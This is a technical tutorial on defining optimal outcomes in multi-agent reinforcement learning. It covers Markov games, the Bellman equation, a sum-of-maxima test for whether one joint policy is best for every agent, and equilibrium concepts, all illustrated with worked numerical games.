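# Defining the best outcome for several agents with different reward functions

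## Several agents with their own rewards

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, an agent learns by trial and error to collect as much numerical reward as it can. An agent is anything that observes a situation and chooses an action. Multi-agent reinforcement learning puts several agents in one environment. Often each agent has its own reward function, so an action that raises one agent's reward may lower another's. Anyone who builds or judges such a system has to decide what counts as the best outcome for the agents as a group. For a single agent, the best outcome has a complete and precise definition.

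The textbook *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Albrecht, Christianos and Schäfer, 2024) describes a warehouse in which a hundred robots fetch items for orders. The designer can reward each robot for the orders it completes itself, or reward all of them whenever any robot completes one. Self-driving cars at a busy junction are a harder case, because every car loses from a collision but each gains by getting through sooner. A developer who splits a software project among language-model agents faces a similar problem if one agent's score depends on speed and another's on the number of faults it finds. So does the developer of a single system that serves several people, such as an assistant that schedules meetings for a whole office, because each person has their own reward function.

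### One agent

The standard model of a single agent's problem is the Markov decision process. It has a set of states x, which are the situations the environment can be in, and a set of actions a. A transition function T(x′ | x, a) gives the probability that action a in state x leads to state x′, and a reward function R(x, a, x′) assigns a number to that step. At each step, the agent observes the state, acts, receives the reward and moves to the next state. "Markov" refers to the assumption that the probabilities of what comes next depend only on the current state and action. A policy π gives the probability of each action in each state.

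A policy's return is the expected value of the discounted sum

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

where rₜ is the reward at step t and γ, the discount factor, is a number from 0 up to but not including 1. Albrecht and colleagues give two equivalent readings of γ. It may be a weight, so that a reward t steps away counts for γᵗ of its face value, or 1 − γ may be the probability that the whole process stops after any given step. On either reading the sum stays finite even if the process could run forever: if no reward exceeds r_max, the return cannot exceed r_max/(1 − γ). A process that does end fits the same formula by a convention. Its final state leads only back to itself and pays 0 from then on.

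Now write V(x) for the highest return the agent can get starting from state x. The Bellman equation, which takes its name from the mathematician Richard Bellman, ties these values to one another:

V(x) = maxₐ Σₓ′ T(x′ | x, a) [R(x, a, x′) + γV(x′)]

The most an agent can expect to get from a state is the expected reward of the next step plus γ times the most it can expect to get from the next state, if it takes the action that makes this total largest. To evaluate a fixed policy instead, we replace the maximum with an average over the actions the policy chooses.

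A rover on Mars, also from Albrecht and colleagues, makes a good exercise. It must bring samples back to base, and arriving is worth 10. It can drive straight down a steep slope, with an even chance of arriving or of being wrecked at a cost of 10, so the slope is worth exactly 0. Or it can go the long way round, past site A and then site B. Each of the first two legs costs 1 if all goes well, but the rover may get stuck for good at a cost of 3, with probability 0.1 on the leg to A and 0.2 on the leg to B. The last leg is safe. Set γ at 0.95 and work backwards from the base:

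- from site B, the value is 10;
- from site A, it is 0.8 × (−1 + 0.95 × 10) + 0.2 × (−3) = 6.2;
- from the start by the long way, it is 0.9 × (−1 + 0.95 × 6.2) + 0.1 × (−3), or about 4.1.

The long way is better, 4.1 to 0. But with γ at 0.5, the distant reward of 10 is discounted so heavily that the long way is worth slightly less than zero, and the best policy is to risk the slope. Each answer is correct for its discount factor, which is part of the objective and has to be chosen before "best" is defined.

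Working backwards fails when a state can lead back to itself, because the state's value then appears on both sides of its own equation, but ordinary algebra can still solve that equation. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) uses the example of a slippery corridor. A step into the last cell succeeds with probability 0.8 and then earns 1; otherwise the agent stays where it is. With γ = 0.9, the value V of the cell next to the last satisfies V = 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.9 × V, so V = 0.8/0.82, or about 0.976.

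The central theorem about this model is that every Markov decision process with finitely many states and actions and a discount factor below 1 has a policy that is best from every state at once. In symbols, there is a policy π⋆ such that

V^π⋆(x) ≥ V^π(x) for every state x and every policy π,

where V^π(x) is the return of policy π starting from x. The lecture slides *basics MDP*, which cite Puterman's 1994 textbook for the result, add that π⋆ can be deterministic and stationary: it picks one definite action in each state and never needs to consult the clock or the past. None of this is true by definition. As RL Theory's *The Fundamental Theorem* points out, it is not clear at the outset that an optimal policy exists at all. One could imagine a policy that is best from one state, a rival that is best from another, and nothing that is best from both.

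The proof rules this out with a shrinking argument. We guess a value for every state, put the guesses into the right-hand side of the Bellman equation, and use the results as new guesses. If two sets of guesses differ by at most d in any state, the new sets differ by at most γd, because the equation multiplies future values by γ. Repeating this shrinks the difference towards zero. So exactly one set of values solves the equation, and an agent that always picks an action attaining the maximum achieves those values from every state. Garrido-Merchán singles out two facts that make this work: we can maximise in each state separately, taking the values of the other states as given, and randomising never beats the best single action. Both can fail when a second agent is also choosing actions.

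### Several agents

The model for that situation is the Markov game, which game theorists call a stochastic game. Shapley (1953) introduced it in *Stochastic Games*, and Solan and Vieille (2015), in *Stochastic games*, call it the first general dynamic model of a game. Shapley studied two players with opposed interests, and instead of the discount factor that later writers use, he assumed a positive chance at every step that play stops. The lecture notes *Shapley's Stochastic Games* show that if this chance is always at least q and no payoff is larger than M in size, the expected total is at most M/q. This is the same bound as r_max/(1 − γ), with q in place of 1 − γ.

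Littman (1994), in *Markov Games as a Framework for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, brought the model to artificial intelligence. He objected that a Markov decision process can represent other agents only as part of the environment, with fixed behaviour, whereas a Markov game allows several agents to adapt. He covered only the case of two agents with directly opposed goals, and a later thesis, *Learning in Markov Games with Incomplete Information*, extended his framework to two agents with any rewards. UoE Agents' *Common Inaccuracies in Multi-Agent RL Research* traces the model to Shapley and the name "Markov game" to papers of the 1960s, although researchers often cite Littman as the model's inventor.

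A Markov game extends a Markov decision process to n agents, who all see the state and choose their actions at the same time. The single action becomes a joint action a = (a₁, …, aₙ), with one entry for each agent, and the single reward function becomes a list R₁, …, Rₙ, with one function for each agent. The states and discount factor stay the same, but the transition probabilities now depend on the joint action. When n = 1, a Markov game is a Markov decision process.

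A joint policy π = (π₁, …, πₙ) specifies how every agent acts in every state. Policies can be more elaborate than that. Farina (2024), in *Markov (aka stochastic) games*, starts from policies that may use the entire history of play, and then narrows them to policies that depend on the state and the time, and finally to stationary ones that depend on the state alone. "Policy" will mean a stationary policy here unless the text says otherwise. Agent i's return under the joint policy is

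Uᵢ(π) = E[Σₜ γᵗ Rᵢ(xₜ, aₜ, xₜ₊₁)]

where the expectation E averages over the starting state, the agents' random choices and the random transitions. Collecting the returns of all the agents gives the return vector, U(π) = (U₁(π), …, Uₙ(π)).

Computing this vector for a given joint policy is no harder in principle than evaluating one agent's policy. Once every agent's behaviour is fixed, each agent's values satisfy a Bellman equation with an average in place of the maximum. These equations are linear, and Farina shows that they have exactly one solution whenever γ is below 1. But unlike two numbers, two vectors can't always be ranked, because each may be larger in a different entry. A joint policy that is best for every agent may therefore not exist.

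UoE Agents object that a problem with several agents is ill-posed if it says only that each agent maximises its own return, as many research papers do. One can in principle check whether a policy for a Markov decision process is optimal, but one usually cannot check this for a single agent's policy in a Markov game, because the agent's return depends on the other agents' policies, which the problem statement leaves out. The notation Uᵢ(π) therefore includes the whole joint policy π.

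### Shared, opposed and mixed rewards

The difficulty of choosing an objective depends mostly on how the reward functions relate to one another. In a shared-reward game, R₁ = R₂ = … = Rₙ. Every entry of the return vector is then the same number, so comparing joint policies is as simple as it was with one agent, although getting separate agents to act on the comparison may be harder. In a zero-sum game, the rewards add up to 0 at every step, so with two agents, one gains exactly what the other loses. Chess is the usual example, with +1 for the winner and −1 for the loser. A general-sum game places no restriction on the rewards. This class includes the other two, but people mostly use the name for games in which the agents' interests agree in some respects and conflict in others. Examples include the cars at the junction and automated traders, who must agree on a price before either can profit.

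The same task can fall into different classes of game depending on how the designer assigns rewards. Albrecht and colleagues use a foraging problem in which robots on a grid collect items, some of them too heavy for one robot. If every robot receives 1 whenever anyone collects an item, this is a shared-reward game. If only the robots that helped collect it receive a reward, the game is general-sum. A robot still needs help with the heavy items, but it now gains by reaching the light ones before the others do.

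### The field example

The calculations from here on use a small general-sum game. Two agents use a field, and the discount factor is 0.5. In each period, each agent either restrains itself or grabs. If both restrain, each gets 2 and the field survives to the next period. If one grabs while the other restrains, the one that grabs gets 5, the other gets 0, and the game ends. If both grab, each gets 2 and the game ends.

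The game has two states, the field in use and the field gone. Once the field is gone, it stays gone and every reward is 0, so a joint policy only has to specify what each agent does while the field lasts. If both agents always restrain, each one's return is 2 + 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + … = 4, which also follows from the Bellman equation V = 2 + 0.5V. In the other three cases, the game ends after one period, so each agent's return is its reward for that period.

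| Agent 1 | Agent 2 | Rewards in the period | The field | Returns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| restrains | restrains | (2, 2) | survives | (4, 4) |
| grabs | restrains | (5, 0) | gone | (5, 0) |
| restrains | grabs | (0, 5) | gone | (0, 5) |
| grabs | grabs | (2, 2) | gone | (2, 2) |

In the first period, each agent receives the same reward whether both restrain or both grab. The difference between (4, 4) and (2, 2) comes entirely from the field's survival, so it depends on the discount factor γ. Joint restraint is worth 2/(1 − γ) to each agent, which is 4 when γ is 0.5, 5 when γ is 0.6, and 20 when γ is 0.9. The other three rows of the table do not depend on γ. When γ is 0.5, each agent gets more from joint restraint than the 2 it gets when both grab, but less than the 5 it would get by grabbing alone.

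The table covers the four joint policies without randomness, but the same equation applies when agents randomise. Suppose each agent tosses a fair coin every period to decide whether to grab. The four joint actions are then equally likely, so an agent's expected reward in a period is (2 + 5 + 0 + 2)/4 = 2.25, and the field survives with probability ¼. The equation becomes V = 2.25 + 0.5 × ¼ × V, so each agent's return is 18/7, or about 2.57.

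## Testing whether one joint policy is best for every agent

In the field example, both agents do better when both restrain themselves, with returns of (4, 4), than when both grab, with returns of (2, 2). But agent 1 gets more from (5, 0) than from (4, 4), while agent 2 gets more from (4, 4), and the two reward functions don't determine whose gain should count for more. Return vectors have only a partial order. One vector is better than another if it is at least as large in every entry and larger in at least one, and for many pairs neither vector is better.

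Even a single agent's policies may be only partially ordered. As Roijers, Vamplew and colleagues (2014) note in *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making*, one policy can be worth more than another from one state and less from a second state. By the theorem in the previous section, some policy is still best from every state. From any one state, a single agent's policies are also completely ordered, because their returns are single numbers. With several rewards, two policies may be incomparable even from the same state, and no theorem guarantees a policy that is at least as good as all the others.

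*A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2021) explains that a problem with one reward has a unique optimal value, even if several policies attain it, while a problem with several rewards can have many possibly optimal value vectors, depending on the user's priorities. Roijers and colleagues conclude that nobody can say which values are optimal without knowing how to prioritise the objectives. They discuss one decision maker with several goals, such as a transport system meant to reduce both delays and pollution, but the same reasoning applies when each entry in the value vector belongs to a different agent.

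### One agent's problem taken alone

A separate difficulty lies behind the objection from UoE Agents that "each agent maximises its own return" is ill-posed: one agent's best policy may depend on what the others do. The field example shows this once γ is 0.9, when joint restraint is worth 20 to each agent. If agent 2 always restrains itself, agent 1 gets 20 by restraining and 5 by grabbing. If agent 2 always grabs, agent 1 gets 0 by restraining and 2 by grabbing. And if agent 2 grabs with probability p in each period, agent 1 gets

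- 5 − 3p by grabbing at once;
- 2(1 − p)/(1 − 0.9(1 − p)) by always restraining.

The two are equal when p is about 0.27. Agent 1 should restrain itself when p is lower and grab when p is higher, so we can't determine which choice maximises its return without specifying p.

One way to complete the problem's definition is to fix the other agents' policies. Their behaviour then becomes part of the transition probabilities and rewards, and Garrido-Merchán proves that the remaining agent faces an ordinary Markov decision process, which has an optimal policy in the usual sense. This result does not apply while the other agents are still learning, because the decision process changes as they do. In *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning: a critical survey*, Shoham, Powers and Grenager (2003) favour a version of this approach for artificial intelligence, in which one chooses the kinds of agent the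 learner will meet and looks for the learning strategy that performs best with them.

UoE Agents recommend a condition on all the policies at once. Write π₋ᵢ for the policies of every agent except i. The task is then to find a joint policy π such that, for every agent i,

Uᵢ(πᵢ, π₋ᵢ) ≥ Uᵢ(πᵢ′, π₋ᵢ) for every policy πᵢ′.

A Nash equilibrium is a joint policy from which no agent gains by changing only its own policy. With one agent, there are no other agents' policies π₋ᵢ to hold fixed, so the condition reduces to "π₁ maximises U₁". Garrido-Merchán proves that equilibrium also reduces to optimality when the equilibrium must hold from every state. With one agent, such a policy picks an action in each state that is best given the policy's own values. Those values therefore solve the Bellman optimality equation, whose only solution is the optimal values. Equilibrium and optimality are thus the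 same for one agent, but an equilibrium among several agents need not be best for any of them.

The two difficulties can occur separately. When γ is 0.5, grabbing is each agent's best policy whatever the other does, so we can find agent 1's best policy without knowing p, but no joint policy is best for both agents. When γ is 0.9, agent 1's best policy depends on what agent 2 does, but joint restraint is best for both agents because it gives each of them 20, the most either can get from any joint policy.

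### Where the one-agent proof breaks

The one-agent proof relied on the Bellman update being a contraction. The update shrinks the difference between any two sets of guessed values by at least the factor γ, so it has exactly one solution. When two agents choose separately, we have to replace the maximum in each state with a pair of actions that are best against each other. If several pairs qualify, we need a rule for choosing among them.

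In the field example with γ = 0.9, if both agents guess that a surviving field will be worth v to each of them next period, joint restraint is worth 2 + 0.9v to each. The values of the other joint actions don't change. When more than one pair of actions is an equilibrium, the agents play the one that gives both of them more. If they guess 20, joint restraint is worth 20, more than the 5 from grabbing alone, so both restrain themselves and the updated value is again 20. If they guess 2, joint restraint is worth only 3.8, so both grab and the updated value is again 2. The gap between the two guesses is still 18 after the update, whereas a contraction with factor 0.9 would have reduced it to at most 16.2.

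An update can even move nearby guesses further apart. A guess of 3.3 makes joint restraint worth 4.97, just under 5, so both agents grab and the value becomes 2. A guess of 3.4 makes it worth 5.06, so both restrain themselves. The difference grows from 0.1 to 3.06. Repeating the update from 3.3 keeps giving 2, while from 3.4 the value climbs towards 20. With one agent, the starting guess never affects where the values end up. Between the equilibria worth 2 and 20 is another, in which both agents grab with probability about 0.27 and each gets about 4.2.

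In *Robustness and sample complexity of model-based MARL for general-sum Markov games*, Subramanian, Sinha and Mahajan (2021) also trace the loss of a unique value to the best-response update, which is not a contraction in general outside two-player zero-sum games. Proofs that an equilibrium exists therefore have to use a different kind of fixed-point theorem, which guarantees at least one solution but doesn't rule out others. *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* (2026) adds that equilibria of the same game may differ substantially in both each agent's payoff and the total payoff.

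A better rule for choosing among pairs of actions would not fix the method. *Cyclic Equilibria in Markov Games* (Zinkevich, Greenwald and Littman, 2005) describes a two-state game with γ = 0.75 in which only agent 1 acts in the first state and only agent 2 acts in the second. The acting agent either keeps the game in its current state or moves it to the other.

| State | Choice | Reward to agent 1 | Reward to agent 2 |
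|---|---|---|---|
| First | agent 1 keeps | 1 | 0 |
| First | agent 1 sends | 0 | 3 |
| Second | agent 2 keeps | 3 | 1 |
| Second | agent 2 sends | 0 | 0 |

If agent 2 keeps, agent 1 can get 9 by sending and only 4 by keeping, so it sends. Agent 2 then gets about 5.1 by sending and 4 by keeping, so it sends too. Agent 1 now gets nothing by sending and goes back to keeping, which makes agent 2 keep, and the cycle starts again. In the only stationary equilibrium, agent 1 sends with probability 2/3 and agent 2 sends with probability 5/12.

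Zinkevich and colleagues prove that no rule for choosing an equilibrium in each state makes the repeated update converge to this equilibrium's values if the guesses start at zero. They also tried several such methods on randomly generated games in which both agents act at once. In 26% of the games with ten states and three actions per agent, none of the methods converged to a stationary equilibrium.

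### The sum-of-maxima test

These problems arise because the agents choose separately. To test whether any joint policy is best for every agent, we can imagine one controller who chooses all the agents' actions. For the controller, a joint action is a single action, so maximizing agent i's return is an ordinary Markov decision problem. By the one-agent theorem, the highest return that any joint policy gives agent i, which we call Mᵢ, is well defined. The sum of all the agents' rewards is also a single reward, so the highest total return, W, is well defined too.

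A joint policy that is best for every agent exists exactly when W = M₁ + … + Mₙ. The proof takes three lines:

1. No joint policy gives agent i more than Mᵢ, so no total exceeds M₁ + … + Mₙ, and W cannot exceed it either.
2. If some joint policy gives every agent its Mᵢ, its total is M₁ + … + Mₙ, so W equals that sum.
3. If W equals that sum, take a joint policy with total W: the shortfalls Mᵢ − Uᵢ(π) are never negative and add up to 0, so every one of them is 0.

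In the field example with γ = 0.5, a controller working only for agent 1 has it grab at once while agent 2 restrains itself. This gives agent 1 its maximum return of 5, since waiting one period first would give 2 + 0.5 × 5 = 4.5. By symmetry, agent 2's maximum is also 5. A controller working for the total has both agents restrain themselves, which gives the maximum total of 8. A joint policy that was best for both agents would give a total of 5 + 5 = 10, so no such policy exists. This holds even for policies that randomise, take turns or depend on the past, because by the one-agent theorem none of them can beat the best deterministic policy for any of the three objectives.

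The answer changes as the agents become more patient.

| γ | Each agent's maximum | Sum of the maxima | Maximum of the sum | Is one joint policy best for both? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 10 | 5 | no |
| 0.5 | 5 | 10 | 8 | no |
| 0.6 | 5 | 10 | 10 | yes |
| 0.9 | 20 | 40 | 40 | yes |

When the discount factor is 0.6 or higher, the future of the field is worth at least as much to each agent as taking 5 now, and joint restraint is best for both. In this two-agent problem, the discount factor determines whether the agents' interests conflict.

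The game of keeping and sending is harder to judge by eye. Starting from the first state, agent 1 can get at most 9, if it sends and agent 2 then keeps forever. Agent 2 can get at most 48/7, or about 6.86, which requires both agents to send every time. These maximums add up to about 15.86, but the highest total any joint policy can achieve is 15, so the game has no common optimum, although it comes close.

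The gap is the difference between the sum of the agents' individual maxima and W. Under the joint policy with the highest total, the agents' shortfalls from their own maxima add up to exactly the gap, so no agent falls short by more than the gap. In the field with γ at 0.5, the gap is 2 and each agent falls short by 1. If the n individual maxima and W may each be off by up to ε, a computed gap larger than (n + 1)ε proves that no common optimum exists, while a smaller one leaves the question open.

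Changing the units of an agent's reward can change the size of the gap, but not whether it is zero. For example, multiplying all of agent 1's rewards by ten changes the comparison from 10 against 8 to 55 against 50, so the gap grows from 2 to 5. The test therefore does not require a decision about how one agent's reward compares with another's.

### Which starting states the test covers

Each agent's return is an average over the starting state. If ρ(x) is the probability of starting in state x, then

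Uᵢ(π) = Σₓ ρ(x) Vᵢ^π(x),

where Vᵢ^π(x) is agent i's return from x. If ρ gives every state a positive probability, a joint policy that passes the test is best for every agent from every state. To see why, let π⋆ be a policy that is best for agent i from every state, which exists by the one-agent theorem. Any other policy π falls short of it by

Σₓ ρ(x) [Vᵢ^π⋆(x) − Vᵢ^π(x)].

No term in this sum is negative, so π can match π⋆ on average only by matching it in every state.

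Without that condition, the test can miss a conflict. For example, the field with γ = 0.9 could have a third state, unreachable from the field, where the joint action gives a prize of 1 to one of the two agents and ends the game. If every game starts with the field in use, the agents' maxima add up to 20 + 20 = 40, which equals the highest total, so the test finds a common optimum. If one game in a hundred starts in the new state instead, each agent's maximum is 0.99 × 20 + 0.01 × 1 = 19.81. The maxima then add up to 39.62, but the highest total is 39.61 because only one agent can have the prize.

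*Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026) makes the same distinction for one agent, since a policy can be optimal from a given start and still take bad actions in states it never reaches from there. Giving every state some weight in the starting distribution prevents this, but is not always necessary. *Dynamic Programming* (2024) proves that if a policy's transitions are strongly irreducible, which roughly means that the policy can get from any state to any other, then a policy that is optimal from one state is optimal from all of them. A designer who cares only about the usual start can use the usual starting distribution. If a fault or an outside disturbance could put the system in some other state, it is safer to give every state some weight.

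### Games that pass

A game with one agent always passes, because M₁ and W are the same number. A game with identical rewards also passes, because every agent has the same maximum M and the highest total is nM. Hanna tells students in *Advanced Topics in Reinforcement Learning* that agents with the same reward function should maximise the expected return in each state, and introduces other solution concepts only for agents whose rewards differ. A game also passes if each agent's reward is a positive multiple of one common function, because the agents then all rank joint policies the same way.

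Agents can also disagree about most joint policies and still share a favourite. In the stag hunt, a standard one-shot game, two hunters get 4 each if both hunt the stag and 3 each if both hunt hares. If only one hunts the stag, that hunter gets 1 and the other gets 3. The hunters disagree about the outcomes in which only one of them hunts the stag, but hunting it together is best for both and also gives the highest total. The test is simpler when agents don't affect each other. For two rovers on opposite sides of Mars, the joint policy in which each follows its own best policy is best for both, so "each agent maximises its own return" is a good problem statement.

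It is less clear how often agents that do interact share a favourite joint action. Shoham and colleagues discuss learning methods that rely on a "globally optimal action profile", a joint action that gives every agent at least as much reward as any other would, and remark that natural examples are hard to find outside games with identical rewards. Those methods require more than the test does, because they need such a joint action in every intermediate game the learner constructs, not just under the true values. But a rough calculation also suggests that shared favourites are rare. Two agents with three actions each have nine joint actions, and if their rewards are independent random numbers, the chance that both prefer the same one is 1 in 9. For three such agents, with 27 joint actions, it is 1 in 729. Real rewards aren't independent, and a designer can deliberately make them agree. Without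 that effort, or a strong common interest like the survival of the field, the test is more likely to fail than pass.

Passing this test shows only that some joint policy is best for every agent. Agents that learn separately may still fail to find it. In a stag hunt, for example, two hunters may both give up on the stag because each doubts that the other will help hunt it.

### Why zero-sum games fail despite having a value

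Two-player zero-sum games have a unique value, which other games with several agents can lack. Garrido-Merchán explains why Shapley's 1953 argument works for them. In each state, the update uses the return that agent 1 can guarantee itself against the most damaging reply. If each entry in a payoff table changes by at most d, the guaranteed return also changes by at most d, so discounting shrinks differences by the factor γ, as it does with one agent. *Independent Learning in Stochastic Games* (2021) notes that this iteration has no counterpart for general-sum games, where the value of a game is not unique.

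Two equilibria of a zero-sum game can't have different values. Suppose one gave agent 1 a return of 3 and another gave it 5. In the second, agent 2 can't push agent 1's return below 5 by changing its own policy, so agent 1's policy earns at least 5 against any policy of agent 2. Agent 1 could then gain by switching to that policy in the first equilibrium, so the first would not be an equilibrium.

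None of this makes any joint policy best for both agents. The total is always 0, so W = 0. Agent 1's maximum is the highest value of U₁ over all joint policies, and agent 2's maximum is the negative of the lowest. The sum of the maxima is therefore the highest value of U₁ minus the lowest, which is zero only if every joint policy gives the same returns.

Garrido-Merchán analyzes a game that alternates between two states, with γ at 0.9. In the first state, agent 1 wins or loses 1 depending on whether the two agents' choices match. In the second, its reward is 0, 3, 2 or −1, depending on the joint action. The value of the game to agent 1, starting from the first state, is about 4.74. If a controller chose both agents' actions to maximize agent 1's return, agent 1 would receive 1 and 3 in turn, for a return of about 19.47. A controller maximizing agent 2's return would make agent 1 lose 1 at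 every step, which gives agent 2 a return of 10. These two maxima add up to about 29.47, but the highest total return under any single joint policy is 0, so no joint policy is best for both agents.

Agent 1 can secure the value of 4.74 even when agent 2 does its best to stop it. This value lies well inside the range from −10 to 19.47. Agent 1 can get more if agent 2 does not play its best reply, and it gets 6.71 in one such pair of policies that Garrido-Merchán evaluates. With three or more agents, a zero-sum game may not even have a unique value, because its equilibria may give the same agent different returns.

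## Choosing what will count as a solution

When no joint policy is best for every agent, someone has to choose a rule for deciding which joint policies count as solutions. Game theorists call such a rule a solution concept. As Garrido-Merchán points out, most solution concepts start from one of two descriptions of a single agent's optimal policy, either that it has the highest return or that no change to it would be an improvement. With one agent, both descriptions fit the same policies, but in the field example with γ at 0.5, they fit different ones. When both agents grab, neither can improve its return by changing only its own policy, but their total return is 4, and the highest possible total is 8.

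### What one agent can do alone

If an agent knows how the others will act, it can compute a best response, a policy that maximises its own return against theirs:

BRᵢ(π₋ᵢ) = argmax over πᵢ of Uᵢ(πᵢ, π₋ᵢ)

Finding a best response to the other agents takes no more computation than solving one Markov decision process. If each of the n − 1 other agents can be in any of k memory states, their memory multiplies the number of states in that process by kⁿ⁻¹. A best response guarantees nothing if the other agents don't act as assumed.

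A minimax policy protects against that. It maximises the return the agent gets when the others do whatever hurts it most, and that return is the agent's security level:

vᵢ = max over πᵢ of min over π₋ᵢ of Uᵢ(πᵢ, π₋ᵢ)

In the field, an agent that grabs gets at least 2, while an agent that restrains itself may get 0, so the minimax policy is to grab, including when γ is 0.9. Two agents who both follow this policy then get 2 each, although each would get 20 if both restrained themselves.

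With one opponent, the security level is the value of a zero-sum game in which the opponent tries only to lower the agent's reward. Shapley's iteration finds it by solving a small linear program in each state on every sweep. Each additional decimal digit of accuracy takes at most about 22 sweeps when the discount factor γ is 0.9 and about 229 when it is 0.99.

### Nash equilibrium

In a Nash equilibrium, every agent's policy is a best response to the others' policies. In the field with γ at 0.5, grabbing is the best response whatever the other agent does, so mutual grabbing is the only equilibrium. Joint restraint is not an equilibrium because an agent that deviates from it gets 5 rather than 4. Game theorists call a joint policy an ε-equilibrium if no agent can gain more than ε by changing its own policy, so joint restraint is an ε-equilibrium for any ε of 1 or more.

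Fink and Takahashi proved separately in 1964 that every discounted Markov game with finitely many states and actions has a stationary equilibrium. In an equilibrium, no agent can gain by changing its policy alone, but two agents who change their policies together may both gain. A game may also have several equilibria, and the definition doesn't determine which one the agents will reach.

The standard example is a one-shot game called battle of the sexes. Two people want to spend the evening together, but one prefers the opera and the other prefers football.

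| | Agent 2: opera | Agent 2: football |
|---|---|---|
| Agent 1: opera | (2, 1) | (0, 0) |
| Agent 1: football | (0, 0) | (1, 2) |

Going to the opera together and going to the football together are both equilibria. In a third equilibrium, each agent picks its own favourite with probability 2/3. Agent 1 then expects 2 × 1/3 = 2/3 from the opera and 1 × 2/3 = 2/3 from football, so it has no reason to change, and the same holds for agent 2. They end up in different places five times in nine. Each gets 2/3 on average, which is less than in either of the other equilibria and no more than its security level. So if two learners "converged to an equilibrium" of this game, agent 1's return could be as high as 2 or as low as 2/3.

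Equilibria are also hard to compute. Even for a one-shot game between two agents, finding one is among the hardest problems in PPAD, a class of search problems that always have a solution but no known efficient general method. According to Garrido-Merchán, finding a stationary equilibrium of a Markov game is at least as hard, even with only two agents who take turns and even if an approximate equilibrium is enough.

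### Equilibria with a shared random signal

Agents who can all see the same coin toss have more options. In battle of the sexes, they can go to the opera on heads and to the football on tails. Neither gains by ignoring the coin if the other follows it, and each gets 1.5 on average.

A signal can do more if each agent sees only part of it. In the game of chicken, two drivers head towards each other, and each can swerve or go straight.

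| | Agent 2: swerve | Agent 2: straight |
|---|---|---|
| Agent 1: swerve | (6, 6) | (2, 7) |
| Agent 1: straight | (7, 2) | (0, 0) |

In two equilibria, one driver swerves and the other goes straight, for a total payoff of 9. In a third, each swerves with probability 2/3 and expects 14/3, for an expected total of 9.33. Suppose a mediator draws "both swerve" with probability ½ and each of the two outcomes with a single swerve with probability ¼, and privately tells each driver only its own action. A driver told to go straight knows that the other will swerve, so it gets 7 by obeying and 6 by swerving. A driver told to swerve knows that the other will swerve with probability 2/3, so it expects 14/3 whether it obeys or not. Neither driver gains by disobeying, and the expected total is 10.5.

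The mediator's distribution is a correlated equilibrium. Let σ be a probability distribution over joint actions, and let φ be any rule that replaces each recommended action with some action, possibly the same one. Then σ is a correlated equilibrium if, for every agent i and every φ,

E[uᵢ(φ(aᵢ), a₋ᵢ)] ≤ E[uᵢ(a)]

where uᵢ is agent i's payoff and a is drawn from σ. A coarse correlated equilibrium has to satisfy this only for rules φ that always give the same action. The agent must then choose between obeying the signal and committing to one fixed action before it sees the signal.

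In two-by-two games the two definitions agree, but with three actions they can differ. Suppose two players of rock-paper-scissors are both told to make the same throw, chosen at random. Every round is a tie, and no fixed throw would do better on average, so this is a coarse correlated equilibrium. But a player told to throw rock knows that the other will throw rock too and could win by throwing paper, so this is not a correlated equilibrium.

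The weaker definition matters because simple learners can satisfy it. An agent's regret is the extra payoff it would have earned if it had played its best single action in every round so far. If every agent's average regret goes to zero, the frequencies of their joint actions approach the set of coarse correlated equilibria. In a one-shot game, a linear program can also find either kind of equilibrium and pick the one with the highest total payoff. The program needs one variable for each joint action, so ten agents with five actions each require almost ten million. This computational advantage mostly disappears for stationary policies in Markov games. Efficient methods exist for policies that also depend on the time or the history, but agents need a shared random signal to follow those policies.

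When γ is 0.5, no signal helps in the field, because an agent told to restrain itself does better by grabbing, whatever the other agent has been told.

### Pareto optimality

A joint policy π is Pareto optimal if there is no other joint policy π′ with Uᵢ(π′) ≥ Uᵢ(π) for every agent and a strict inequality for at least one. This condition does not depend on what the agents would choose for themselves. Solving a single Markov decision process, in which a controller maximises the agents' total return, yields one such policy. The result must be Pareto optimal because any joint policy that dominated it would have a higher total. Finding all Pareto optimal policies can take far longer.

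In the field, (4, 4), (5, 0) and (0, 5) are all Pareto optimal, even though one agent gets nothing in two of them. The fourth outcome, (2, 2), is not Pareto optimal, and it is the only equilibrium. Pareto optimality is therefore useful for ruling outcomes out, but we need another criterion to choose among the rest.

The table gives the total return that each rule leads to in the three games.

| Rule | Field, γ = 0.5 | Battle of the sexes | Chicken |
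|---|---|---|---|
| Both agents play minimax policies | 4 | 1.33 | 12 |
| Nash equilibria | 4 | 3, 3 and 1.33 | 9, 9 and 9.33 |
| Correlated equilibrium with the highest total | 4 | 3 | 10.5 |
| Highest total of any joint policy | 8 | 3 | 12 |

The ranking of the rules changes from game to game. In chicken, two cautious drivers both swerve and reach the highest total, which no equilibrium does. In battle of the sexes, two cautious players get the worst total in the table, while two of the equilibria match the best a controller could arrange. Economists call the loss from leaving agents to their own incentives the price of anarchy.

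### Cooperation that depends on history

So far, policies have depended only on the current state. If agents meet repeatedly and remember what happened, they can base their future behaviour on how the others act now. The usual example is the prisoner's dilemma. Two agents each get 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 5 and the other gets 0. Defecting is better whatever the other does, so in a single round the only equilibrium is mutual defection.

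Now the agents play the same game in every period with discount factor γ, and both use a policy called grim trigger, which cooperates until someone defects and then defects forever. Cooperating gives each agent a discounted total of 3/(1 − γ). An agent that defects gets 5 once and 1 in every later period, for a discounted total of 5 + γ/(1 − γ). Cooperating is worth at least as much as defecting exactly when γ is 0.5 or more. When γ is 0.4, an agent gets 5 by cooperating and about 5.67 by defecting. When γ is 0.6, it gets 7.5 by cooperating and 6.5 by defecting.

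The form of the punishment also matters. Tit-for-tat copies the other agent's last action, so it punishes a single defection for only one period. When γ is 0.6, an agent facing tit-for-tat gets 7.5 if it always cooperates, 6.5 if it always defects, and about 7.81 if it alternates between the two. Mutual tit-for-tat becomes an equilibrium only when γ reaches 2/3. Given these thresholds, Garrido-Merchán warns that two experiments with the same learning algorithm can produce opposite results about cooperation because their discount factors differ, or because only one gives its agents memory.

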